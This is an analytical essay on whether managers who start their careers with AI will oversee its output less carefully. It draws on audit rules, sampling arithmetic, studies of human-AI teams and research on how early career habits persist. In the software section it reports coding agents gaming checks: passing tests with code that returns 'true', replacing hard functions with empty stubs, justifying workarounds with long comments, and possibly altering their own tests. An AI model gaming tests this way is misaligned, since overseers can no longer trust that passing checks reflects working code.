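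Even when the duties apply, most will concern what a reviewer is able to do. The law prescribes a specific check only for the remote identification of people from their faces or other physical traits, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers when design and context also cause automation bias, and notes that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. A hiring manager with 400 applications to approve by Friday may know about automation bias and still approve them all.

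### The audit partner's personal duty

Auditors face a more personal obligation. Under *AS 1000*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates audits of public companies in the United States, the partner in charge of an audit must supervise the team and determine that enough suitable evidence supports the significant judgements behind the auditor's report. If a junior auditor used AI to analyse contracts, the partner still has to be satisfied with the evidence. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the PCAOB can fine partners personally and suspend or bar them from working for the firms it oversees.

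Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has explicitly applied the same principle to AI. On 30 March 2026 it published guidance on generative and agentic AI, which it describes as the first from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). Agentic AI can carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. The FRC says the firm and the partner keep full responsibility for audit quality, whatever tools they use.

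In the formula, the AI Act raises β for the company, while an audit standard raises it for a named person. If the circumstance view is right, the audit duty should therefore do more than the Act to keep people checking, and it should work as well on a partner who qualifies in 2035 as on one who qualified in 1995.

But a duty to oversee does not always require reading everything. The FRC describes a "human in the loop" as someone who directs, authorises or reviews what an AI system does while it runs. With an agentic system, that person may set the goal and review the work only at certain points. Someone has to choose those points, and the choice may matter more than how carefully the partner reads.

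### Signing without checking

Supporters of the persistence view can reply that a signature satisfies many rules. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues that naming a human approver meets auditors' expectations and gives a defensible answer about who was responsible, but does not ensure that the analysis was sound. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reports that companies asked to document human oversight under Article 26 tend to point to an organisational chart. The participants who copied the AI's answer to collect a bonus similarly met a requirement without showing that they had checked the answer.

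*AI Output* (Hom, 2026) notes that even well-known accounting firms have published material containing facts invented by AI, and that in some cases human reviewers failed to notice that cited sources did not exist. These firms employ many people trained in checking, so the failures also count against a simple version of the view that checking habits persist.

The reply is stronger when it concerns knowledge. A rule can make Jonas, the manager who recognised only 40% of the errors he looked at, open every document, but it cannot make him recognise more of the errors in each one. Employers could go further by planting errors in documents, as Wiles and colleagues did, and measuring how many their reviewers catch. Reviewers would find it much harder to pass that test by signing documents they hadn't checked. But whoever plants the errors has to know which mistakes matter and what a competent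 reviewer should notice.

Today that knowledge comes largely from people who learned the work before AI. The FRC says its guidance is meant to codify good practice it has already seen in audit firms, and most of those firms' senior staff trained without generative AI. Writing the practice down could help it outlast them, as the circumstance view would predict. But later regulators will have to revise the guidance as the tools change, and to do that they will need to know for themselves what a good check involves. The FRC mentions the possible erosion of human expertise over time as a risk to organisations, but limits its guidance to risks to audit quality.

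## The case that managers trained with AI will oversee it by other methods

Supporters of the new-methods view argue that less reading does not necessarily mean less oversight. The persistence and circumstance views both tend to assume that it does, though they disagree about why managers read AI output. Supporters of the new-methods view argue that reading everything suited the pace at which people wrote. A pre-AI manager may still try to read everything because careful managers used to, but an AI-native manager has less to unlearn.

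Take an invented AI-native manager, Leila, who runs a refunds department where an AI system writes 1,000 letters a day. She could oversee it in four ways without reading everything:

- Software compares the amount in every letter with the customer's payment record (a test).
- Leila reads 200 letters chosen at random (a sample).
- The system cannot send a refund above £500 until a person approves it (a limit).
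- When a customer complains, Leila looks for the cause and adds a test for it (an investigation).

### Overseeing work without reading all of it

In a talk transcribed in Sozai's *Vibe coding in prod*, Eric, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues that managers have always overseen work they lack the expertise to review directly. A chief executive who isn't an accountant spot-checks a few figures, and a product manager who can't read the code tries out the product. Eric predicts that programmers "will forget that the code exists but not that the product exists", much as they stopped reading the machine code their compilers produce.

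The comparison with compilers has a weakness. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that AI coding agents, unlike compilers, have to guess what a vague request means and may alter their own tests. But it also explains why developers are giving up on reading all the code, citing one developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000.

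Some practitioners now reject reading every line of code. Tong (2026), in *Stop Reading Every Line of Code!*, calls this assumption outdated: "A human wrote every line, so a human should read every line." Justin McCarthy, a co-founder of the software company StrongDM, goes further with a rule for his AI team that "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains that StrongDM's AI team needed something to replace review. Ordinary tests failed because the agents learned to pass them with code that simply returned "true". The team instead wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user wants to get done, and often kept them outside the codebase. Other AI systems judge how often the software would satisfy the user. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking*, compares this to hiring an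 outside team to try to break the product.

At OpenAI, a team of three engineers, later seven, produced about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that people could review changes but did not have to. When a user or reviewer found a fault, the team turned the lesson into written guidance or an automatic check. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, but they later wrote down their standards and had agents do the cleaning. Lopopolo does not yet know whether a system built this way will stay coherent over several years.

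The most detailed example is Jarred Sumner's conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the AI system Claude did most of the conversion in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes several layers of checking. Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. Two AI reviewers, told to assume each change was wrong, examined it without seeing the reasoning behind it. Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks, then showed whether the new version behaved like the old one.

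Sumner read some of the output himself, but when he found a fault he usually changed the process that had produced it. At one point, Claude was getting code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June 2026. Willison (2026) found traces of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code and quotes Sumner's remark that "barely anyone noticed".

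Cate (2026), in *What do managers even do now?*, summarises this way of working as "Not the bug, the bug class". On this account, managers put their judgement into the process, so that it applies to every output and not just the ones they have time to open.

### When a human reviewer makes results worse

Full reading takes time, and a reviewer can also overrule correct work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

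The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one research project, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer.

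Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's generative systems. The loss has not disappeared with newer AI, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers. Results varied widely between experiments.

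Individual studies show similar losses. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an AI system detected lies with 90% accuracy, but people who saw its predictions reached 76%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 trial in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A newer trial, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses but did not show that doctors with AI were better than AI alone.

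Other evidence favours keeping people involved. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone because the two made different mistakes. These groups pooled several diagnoses, whereas in a typical review one person can overrule the AI. *AutoAnalysis* similarly found better results where people and AI divided the work, although that comparison cannot establish what caused the improvement.

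This research only partly supports the new-methods view. It gives a reason not to let a weaker reviewer overrule a stronger system case by case, but it rarely examines whether that reviewer would do better by writing tests or setting limits. Most of the older experiments involved choosing from a few options, which differs from looking for a mistake in a long report. They also measured average performance, by which a reviewer who introduces ten trivial errors but prevents one disaster would look harmful, even though an employer might want to keep that reviewer.

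### Reading everything compared with reading a sample

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 letters in Leila's department contain an error. Tom, an invented pre-AI manager, reads all 1,000. He is tired by the afternoon and recognises only 40% of the errors, so he finds 8 and lets 12 through. Leila reads 200 letters at random. Her sample contains 4 errors on average and she recognises 90% of them, so she finds about 3.6 and lets 16.4 through.

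On the first day, Tom clearly does better. But he has found 8 errors in 1,000 letters, so he may conclude that the error rate is 0.8%, less than half the true figure. Leila's sample suggests a much closer 1.8%. Her estimate is still rough, because on most days she will find between one and seven errors, which would suggest a rate between 0.5% and 3.5%. Five days of samples would usually narrow the range to about 1% to 2.6%.

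Suppose half the errors come from an outdated price list. Leila has about an 86% chance of seeing at least one of these on the first day. If she traces the error to the list and corrects the list, the system makes 10 errors a day from then on, and she lets through 8.2 of them on average.

| Errors let through | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom reads everything | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
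| Leila samples and corrects the list | 16.4 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 32.8 |

By the third day, Leila has let through fewer errors in total than Tom. But if Tom corrected the list too, he would let through only 6 a day. Leila's advantage comes from investigating, and sampling helps mainly by leaving her time to investigate. Tom's count would also be more useful if someone planted errors for him to find, as Margondai and colleagues recommend. If he caught four of ten planted errors, he could work out that there were probably about 20 real errors, including the 8 he found.

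Leila's estimate might also improve if colleagues read some of the same letters. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared reviews by one trained staff member with majority votes by three. The majority votes scored about three points higher on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms.

*AutoAnalysis* illustrates oversight by sampling. AI agents searched more than 15,000 records and extracted the results, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system, from a different developer, checked another 30 and found no wrong figures among the extracted results. If one paper in ten contained a mistake, even a perfect checker would find nothing wrong in 30 papers about 4% of the time, so a clean sample of that size cannot rule out a fairly high error rate.

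Leila never opens four-fifths of the letters, so sampling is a poor choice where a single error could be ruinous, and she also needs the £500 limit. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can now meet every goal of code review, but it still calls for people to oversee security-critical code and design decisions with lasting consequences.

### Errors that nobody thought to look for

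A test can catch only the kind of error its author had in mind. Leila's test compares each refund with the customer's payment, so it would pass a letter that gives a matching refund to a customer who wasn't entitled to one. She might see that letter in her sample, but she would recognise the mistake only if she knew the refund rules. Managers need to know the work to choose what to test, decide where to set a limit and recognise which complaint points to a wider fault.

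The software examples do not remove this difficulty. Sumner had a large set of tests and an older program to compare with, but most new work has neither. He had also written Bun's first version himself, before AI coding tools were available. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that evaluation now guides the work from the start instead of coming at the end. One developer in the paper had submitted more than 100,000 lines of code in six months without writing any by hand, but had over 16 years of experience. These cases show that the new methods can work for people who already know the job, but an AI-native manager may not have that knowledge.

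Some faults may not be testable. Eric makes an exception for technical debt, code that works now but will be hard to change later, because only someone who understands the code can detect it. He advises developers to leave code unread only in parts of a program that nothing else depends on. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a further problem with StrongDM's approach. If no person reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the replica used for testing, responsibility for a failure is hard to trace.

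Supporters of the new-methods view can answer that reading has the same limit. Tom won't notice a wrongly granted refund if he doesn't know the rules, however many letters he reads. A random sample at least doesn't depend on guessing where errors will occur. Tests also accumulate, because once Leila adds a check for entitlement, it covers every later letter and stays in place after she leaves, whereas Tom's reading ends when he leaves.

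AI reviewers can also suggest faults that nobody had considered. Sumner's reviewers found memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. But AI reviewers are not reliable enough to settle whether work is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI overseers and found that elaborate records of how the work was done led some overseers to reject correct work.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many people need to know the work in depth. If a few experts can write tests that everyone can use, most AI-native managers could oversee AI well without that knowledge. But if each department has its own unusual errors, each needs someone who can recognise them, and it matters a great deal whether juniors who start with AI learn to.

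### What the new-methods view predicts

The three views lead to different predictions about how AI-native managers will compare with pre-AI managers who do the same job with the same tools and rules.

| View | Amount of output read | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Less | More |
| Circumstance | About the same | About the same |
| New-methods | Less | No more |

To distinguish the persistence view from the new-methods view, researchers would have to measure both how much managers read and how many errors reach customers or colleagues.

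Usage data from Claude Code fit the idea that people move away from approving every step. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let about 20% of sessions run without step-by-step approval, and the share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. But this change comes with experience of the tool, regardless of when a person started work, so it fits the circumstance view at least as well.

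Data on errors are less encouraging. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports figures from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high use of AI, changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and incidents per change rose by 242.7%. The figures do not separate AI-native developers from others, so they cannot test the prediction directly. Osmani also notes that changes went unreviewed because reviewers could not keep up, not because anyone had decided to stop reviewing. The new-methods view requires managers to put tests, samples and limits in place before they stop reading, but in these teams the reading seems to have lapsed without any such plan.

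## Whether the first job causes the difference or selection does

Suppose two banks hire 50 graduates each, and half of the 100 are careful by temperament. The first bank's reputation attracts careful graduates and its recruiters prefer them, so it hires 40 careful graduates and 10 careless ones, while the second hires 10 careful and 40 careless. Neither bank changes how careful its recruits are. Twenty years later, 80% of the first bank's alumni check their work, against 20% of the second's, and an observer could easily credit the first bank's training for a difference that came from hiring.

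Sorting happens again when a board appoints a manager for a style it already wants. The company may then change because the board wanted it to, whatever the manager learned in a first job. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, argue from a theoretical model that owners prefer managers with expertise in a particular task only in complex environments, where managers spend their limited attention in ways that magnify small differences in what they know. For example, a manager trained in accounting might check every figure in an AI-written report but skim the legal clauses.

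To separate the effect of training from that of selection, researchers look for early-career conditions that people could not choose and changes of manager that companies did not choose.

### Chief executives who started work in a recession

People don't choose the state of the economy in the year they turn 24. Schoar and Zuo (2011), in *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, used this fact to study people who ran large American companies at some point between 1992 and 2010. They found some background information on more than 5,300 chief executives (CEOs), and for 2,058 of them a career history from the first job onward with no gap longer than three years.

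Schoar and Zuo set everyone's start at birth year plus 24, the most common age for a first full-time job, instead of using the year each person actually started work. They did this because someone who graduates into a recession can stay at university for another year, and the best-informed graduates may be the most likely to do so. By this measure, 21% of the CEOs started in a recession. These CEOs did tend to start work slightly older, so the precaution seems justified. But only about a fifth of CEOs actually started at 24, so the measure puts some people in the wrong group, which would usually make a real difference look smaller.

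The researchers compared CEOs born in the same decade, so that long-run changes in business would not be mistaken for effects of recessions. Those who started their careers in a recession became CEO about a year and a half sooner, but at companies with about 20% lower sales. They were also 4.3 percentage points more likely to have had their first job at a private firm, and 3.1 points less likely to have had it at one of ten companies known for producing CEOs, such as IBM and General Electric.

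Recruits might learn thrift in a recession wherever they work, or the recession might push them into smaller and private firms, where they learn something different. If the second explanation is right, the gap between the two groups should shrink once the researchers account for the first employer's size and ownership. It shrank by roughly 20% to 50%, depending on the outcome. The difference in company size fell by nearly half, and the difference in the time taken to become CEO fell by about a quarter, from 1.55 years to 1.19.

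These percentages cover only two features of the first employer, and neither measures how a supervisor examined a recruit's work, so the first job as a whole could matter more. They also concern only the CEOs' careers, and Schoar and Zuo did not repeat the adjustment when they studied management style, which is closer to a review habit.

The analysis of management style used a larger group of 4,152 CEOs who had been in post for at least three years. It examined how the same company behaved when it switched between a CEO who had started in a recession and one who had not.

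| Company outcome | Difference under a CEO who started in a recession |
|---|---|
| Investment in buildings and equipment | 0.4% of assets lower |
| Research and development | 0.4% of assets lower |
| Overheads | 1.2% of assets lower |
| Debt, as a share of the market value of assets | 0.8 points lower |
| Sales growth | 1.6 points lower |
| Effective tax rate | 1.7 points higher |
| Return on assets | No significant difference |

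Under a CEO who started in a recession, a company with $1 billion in assets would spend about $4 million less a year on buildings and equipment and about $12 million less on overheads. The differences are modest, but they appear about twenty years after the first job. They are also no larger or smaller in recession years than in other years, which fits the idea of a fixed style. The finding that these CEOs held less cash fits less well, because that is normally the less cautious choice, though Schoar and Zuo suggest that taxes may explain it.

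CEOs who started at the peak of a boom did not differ significantly from those who started in ordinary years. Starting a career in an unusual period therefore does not always have a lasting effect on managers, and the arrival of generative AI may not have one either, even though it was a large change.

To test whether chance could have produced the pattern, Schoar and Zuo assigned the "recession" label at random 1,000 times. Only seven of these trials gave a result for investment as strong as the real one. But a real recession affects everyone born in the same year, and random labels do not reproduce this. The study has thousands of CEOs but far fewer recessions, so its results may be less certain than this test suggests.

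### How far the recession study rules out selection

Recessions might change who goes into management. Schoar and Zuo found no sign of this in the characteristics they could observe. Recession years produced about as many future CEOs as other years, and executives who started in them were about as likely to reach the top. The two groups also held similar numbers of degrees. They seemed equally likely to have attended an Ivy League university, but that estimate was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

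None of these checks covers temperament. A recession could discourage ambitious risk-takers from going into management, so that the people who do are more cautious but have the same degrees. Schoar and Zuo accept that they cannot rule out differences of this kind.

Boards may also have picked the CEOs for their style. A board that wants to cut costs may look for a cost-cutter, and the measured difference then combines the CEO's influence with the company's needs. Schoar and Zuo warn that their figures do not measure the effect of randomly assigning a recession starter to a company. However, a company's previous CEO did not predict whether the next one would be a recession starter, and company policies did not drift significantly in the year before the new CEO arrived. Schoar and Zuo infer from this lack of drift that the board still needed the right person to carry out the change.

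People cannot choose their year of birth, so the study deals better with the first round of sorting than with the second, in which boards choose CEOs.

### Executives formed by the Depression, the war and business school

In *Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences*, Malmendier, Tate and Yan studied CEOs born between 1920 and 1929, who lived through the Great Depression before their first job. These CEOs borrowed less than the tax advantages of debt would have justified. They relied heavily on their companies' own cash and did not sell shares to make up the difference.

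The oldest of these managers were nine when Wall Street crashed, so this evidence is more about upbringing than first jobs. Schoar and Zuo also argue that the sample was too small to separate the effect of growing up in the Depression from that of starting work in a recession.

Malmendier and colleagues found the opposite pattern among CEOs who had served in the military. Companies had more debt under these CEOs than under their predecessors or successors, particularly when the CEO was a veteran of the Second World War. Many men born in the early 1920s lived through both the Depression and the war, and the two experiences seem to have had opposite effects on how much they borrowed as CEOs. Grouping managers by birth year alone would average the two effects.

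Selection is also less of a problem for the wartime result, because the draft left many men little choice about joining the army, which was in a sense an early employer. But serving in a world war involves far more than learning how an organisation works, and these veterans went through decades of further selection before they became CEOs.

Business education provides a third example, because what the schools taught changed. *Learning Not to Diversify* (Jung and Shin, 2019) examined the CEOs of 640 large American companies between 1985 and 2015, a total of 2,031 people according to *How The MBA Changed CEO Decision Making* (Yang, 2018). CEOs with an MBA from before the 1970s tended to favour diversification, meaning the purchase of businesses in unrelated industries. From the early 1970s, business schools began to teach that diversification was bad for shareholders. CEOs who graduated after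 this change held back from it, nearly 20 years after their training. In OERLive's *Corporate strategy may depend on when the CEO earned their MBA*, Shin describes the schools' influence on management as significant, "albeit with a long time lag".

People choose whether to take an MBA, but they have little control over what business schools are teaching when they reach the usual age to attend. Comparing earlier graduates with later ones therefore removes some of the selection, unless business schools also began to attract a different sort of student. The comparison doesn't remove the second stage of selection, when boards choose CEOs. Investors had turned against diversified companies by the time many of the later graduates reached the top, and boards may have wanted CEOs who shared that view.

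Of these studies, only Schoar and Zuo's does much to separate the effect of the era from that of the employer, and only for careers. The Depression study concerns childhood, and the MBA study concerns what a whole generation of students heard, wherever they later worked. The distinction matters for AI because, if the era forms people, almost everyone who started work after about 2023 will share the same habits, whereas if the employer does, AI-native managers from careful firms should check much more than those from careless ones.

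### Scientists whose advisers held patents

*Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (2017), by Pierre Azoulay, Christopher Liu and Toby Stuart, compares biomedical scientists who trained under different advisers after their doctorates. This comparison comes closer to the idea of an imprint from a particular workplace. Scientists whose advisers had patented discoveries were more likely to take out patents themselves later than those whose advisers had stayed away from commercial work.

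Young scientists choose their advisers with care, which leaves room for selection, but Azoulay, Liu and Stuart argue that they choose mainly by research topic and location, and that the adviser's views on commerce play little part. Among scientists who wanted to work on the same topic in the same city, whether the adviser patented would then be nearly a matter of chance. If the later careers of these scientists still differ, the adviser is a more likely cause than the scientists' original outlook.

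Research on a possible drug leads to patents more readily than research on how cells evolved, so a scientist's topic can predict both the adviser's patents and the scientist's own. The researchers have to account for topic in their comparisons before they can treat the adviser's outlook as incidental to the scientist's choice of adviser. A few scientists may also have sought out a commercial adviser without admitting it, and the more often this happened, the less convincing the comparisons are.

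Even if the advisers did cause the difference, they could have done so in several ways. A scientist might have come to believe that patenting is a normal part of the job, or might just have learned how to file an application and whom to call. The same uncertainty would apply to a trainee who learned to review AI output from a careful supervisor.

Still, the logic applies well to review habits. Graduates pick employers for the pay, the place and the profession, and few can find out in advance how their first supervisor will treat AI drafts. When a company assigns trainees on the same scheme to different supervisors, it probably doesn't match them on review habits either. If the trainees' habits still differed years later, after they had all moved to other companies, selection would be a poor explanation.

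### Whether managers have a style of their own

An early imprint can affect a company only if its managers influence what it does. Bertrand and Schoar (2003) made the best-known case that managers do in *Managing with Style*. The study followed about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least three years at two or more companies, using data on about 600 large American companies from 1969 to 1999.

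The researchers first predicted each company's policies from its usual behaviour, the year and measures such as its size and cash flow. To see how much of the remaining variation depended on who was in charge, they then added the managers' identities to the calculation. This raised the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average, and from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions.

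A coincidence at one company could look like a personal style, so Bertrand and Schoar checked whether each manager's pattern reappeared at the next company. For every extra point of cash a company held under a manager, that manager's next company held about 0.74 points more than expected. The figure was 0.65 for research spending but only 0.05 for investment in plant and equipment, so some habits seemed to move with the manager much more than others.

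Bertrand and Schoar also repeated the calculation as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier than they did. The link almost vanished, falling to 0.05 for cash and 0.09 for research spending. Policies therefore seem to have changed after the manager arrived. But a board may decide on a new direction, hire someone suited to it, and wait for that person to start before carrying it out. Bertrand and Schoar recognise this possibility and say they cannot estimate the causal effect of managers.

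In their data, CEOs born ten years later ran companies with about 2.4 points more debt, although birth year is hard to separate from age. CEOs with an MBA made slightly more diversifying acquisitions, which seems to contradict Jung and Shin. But the average CEO in the data was born in 1928, so most of those with MBAs probably earned them before business schools changed their teaching. An average across all graduates would have been a poor predictor of what the next generation of graduates would do.

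### Changes of CEO that the company did not choose

A death or serious illness can remove a CEO whom the board wanted to keep. *Good and Bad CEOs* (2026) explains that such cases are useful to researchers because deaths occur mostly at random across companies and boards don't choose them.

*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) used departures of this kind to look for personal styles. Some new CEOs might borrow more than their predecessors and others less, so the average change could be zero even if every CEO had a strong style. The paper therefore looked at how widely the changes varied. If managers impose their own preferences, policies should change by unusually large amounts, in either direction, when a new manager takes over.

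Policies changed more than usual after dismissals and other such departures, but not after departures that the company had not chosen. The changes were larger where the company probably had more candidates to choose from, which suggests that boards wanted a particular style and found it more easily when they had more choice. *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011) gives the researchers' own summary of an earlier version of the study, which covered 8,615 companies between 1990 and 2007. They found no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, debt or profitability after unplanned departures, a result they called surprising.

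This does not prove that managers have no styles. When a CEO dies, the board still chooses the successor, and it may look for somebody similar. If both CEOs strongly prefer low debt, there would be no swing. Deaths in office are also rare. *Good and Bad CEOs* counts 449 at publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2012, and only 152 of them, fewer than five a year, were sudden. Differences as small as those in the recession study could be hard to detect with so few cases.

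The findings count more strongly against the claim that managers take a style with them. Fee and colleagues report that styles do not transfer between employers, which contradicts the patterns Bertrand and Schoar found for cash and research spending. They also argue that the standard statistical test for manager effects is unsuitable.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's work and mostly got weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers to companies where those managers had never worked. These invented careers explained company policies about as well as the real ones did. A likely reason is that a company's debt or spending tends to stay high or low for several years in a row. Any run of years will then look distinctive, and the calculation will attribute the difference to whichever manager is listed for those years.

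Bertrand and Schoar's remaining result is narrower than their title suggests. Companies often change course under a new manager picked by the board, and the change tends to come after the manager arrives. It is uncertain how much of this reflects the manager's own style, and whether that style moves with the manager to the next company. The statistical objection applies less to Schoar and Zuo's result, because they estimated one difference between two groups instead of a separate effect for each of several hundred managers. The objection that boards choose their managers still applies.

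The evidence from outside the boardroom that people carry habits from job to job also still holds, because it came from a different method. The insurance staff whose past experience held back their performance were not hired for their old habits, and their managers complained about them.

A review habit may be more like those habits than like a policy on debt. Boards pay close attention to debt when they appoint a CEO, so a CEO's approach to it is especially unlikely to be one the board didn't choose. Few employers ask candidates for a middle-management post how they check AI output. If nobody selects for the habit, it can enter a company unnoticed, as the advisers' views on patents reached their trainees. Jarosiewicz and Ross also suggest that style may be too complex to observe in financial statements, and a habit of reading drafts carefully would hardly show up there.

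### What selection means for comparing the two generations

No study estimates what share of an imprint is causal. There is good evidence that conditions people did not choose at the start of their careers can affect where they end up decades later, and reasonably good evidence that a supervisor can pass on a practice the trainee did not seek out. The evidence is weak that such an influence then changes a whole company against the wishes of those who appoint its managers. Early experience with AI review therefore probably has a real but modest effect on individuals, which employers can strengthen or cancel through the people they promote.

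Researchers who want to measure that effect cannot simply copy the recession study. Recessions recur, so Schoar and Zuo could compare people born only a few years apart who started work in good and bad times. Generative AI arrived once, so it is again hard to separate the effects of age, period and cohort.

Comparing people who started in the same year at employers that adopted AI at different speeds solves the problem of timing. But recruits can choose between those employers, and people who enjoy working with AI may prefer the early adopters, so selection could still explain the difference. Assigning trainees to supervisors within one company would avoid both problems, but it would measure the effect of a supervisor, not of the whole era.

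Schoar and Zuo's use of birth year could still help. If employers hire fewer juniors because AI does some of their work, the people they do hire may be unusually able or unusually good with AI, and others may stay at university longer. A comparison based on actual starting dates would mix these changes with the effect of the first job. Using birth year to group people by when they would normally have started would account for those who delayed, but not for those who were never hired.

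The first AI-native managers will also be an unusual group, because only people who rose very quickly can be managers already. Schoar and Zuo had a similar problem, since the CEOs from later generations in their data had to have risen fast to appear in it. They repeated their analysis using only fast risers from every period, and their conclusions about early careers were largely unchanged. A survey of managers in 2028 should likewise compare AI-native managers with older ones who also got their first management post within about five years.

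Selection can also hide an imprint. Suppose 60 of 100 pre-AI candidates for management posts check AI output by habit, but only 30 of 100 AI-native candidates do. A bank tests for the habit and appoints 20 people from each group, all of whom have it. A survey of the bank's managers would show no difference between the generations, despite the large difference among the candidates. If the bank needed 40 managers from each group, it would find enough among the pre-AI candidates but would be 10 short among the AI-native ones.

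The imprint would then appear first as a shortage of careful reviewers. In later work, Schoar and Zuo found that a company's share price tends to rise when it announces the appointment of a CEO who started their career in a recession, and they take this as evidence that such CEOs are in limited supply. Employers could likewise have trouble finding careful reviewers well before the average manager checks any less.

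## How long early habits last after people change workplaces

A habit formed in a first job can affect how a manager reviews AI only if it lasts until that person becomes a manager, which often takes ten years or more and several changes of employer. Some of the best evidence on how well early habits last comes from American medicine, because insurance claims show what individual doctors did in each place they worked. There is less evidence on auditors, but it is relevant because their work consists largely of checking.

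### Doctors who trained in high-spending regions

Doctors in different parts of the United States treat similar patients very differently. Molitor (2016) notes in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* that Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, spent $13,596 per person in Miami and $7,998 in Minneapolis in 2012. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, race and prices. During residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school, new doctors pick up local standards for how much care to give.

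*Spending Patterns in Region of Residency Training and Subsequent Expenditures* (Chen, Petterson and colleagues, 2014) examined whether doctors keep those standards, using data on 2,851 family doctors and internists who finished residency between 1992 and 2010. The researchers classed each doctor's training region and current region as low-, average- or high-spending, then compared what the doctors' Medicare patients cost in 2011. The table compares doctors who now practise in the same kind of region, so the main known difference between them is where they trained.

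| Where the doctors now practise | Extra yearly cost per patient if they trained in a high-spending region instead of a low-spending one | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-spending region | $1,926 | $889 to $2,963 |
| Average-spending region | $897 | $71 to $1,723 |
| Low-spending region | $533 | −$46 to $1,112 |

After adjusting for differences between patients, communities and doctors, Chen and colleagues estimated the overall gap at 7% (confidence interval 2% to 12%), or about $522 per patient.

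The gap was much larger among recent trainees. According to George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014), doctors within seven years of residency spent 29% ($2,434) more per patient if they had trained in a high-spending region. The difference lasted for up to 15 years after training but was no longer statistically significant among doctors 16 to 19 years out.

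This looks like an imprint that fades over about 15 years, but the claims data all come from one year, so the pattern could also be a cohort effect. The doctors who were 16 to 19 years out of residency had finished between 1992 and 1995, and their imprint may never have been as strong, for example if residencies in different regions were more alike then.

Selection could also explain some of the gap, because a student who likes ordering tests may prefer to train where doctors order many of them. Few doctors made the most informative moves. Only 97 of the 1,024 who trained in low-spending regions went on to practise in high-spending ones.

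The physician Robert Phillips and several of the same researchers later repeated the study with smaller areas, which describe a doctor's surroundings more closely. In *The Effects of Training Institution Practice Costs, Quality, and Other Characteristics* (Phillips, Petterson and colleagues, 2017), they again found that the training imprint persisted wherever doctors went on to practise. According to the AFP Community Blog (2017), the sample was 3,075 doctors who had finished residency in the same years as those in the first study, so the second study is not a fully independent confirmation.

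### Cardiologists who moved

Molitor followed cardiologists before and after they moved to another region. The study covers 19,945 cardiologists who treated Medicare patients for heart attacks between 1998 and 2012, of whom 3,089 moved. A cardiologist can send a heart attack patient for catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to find the blockage, or try drugs first and wait. Molitor recorded whether each patient had the procedure within two days.

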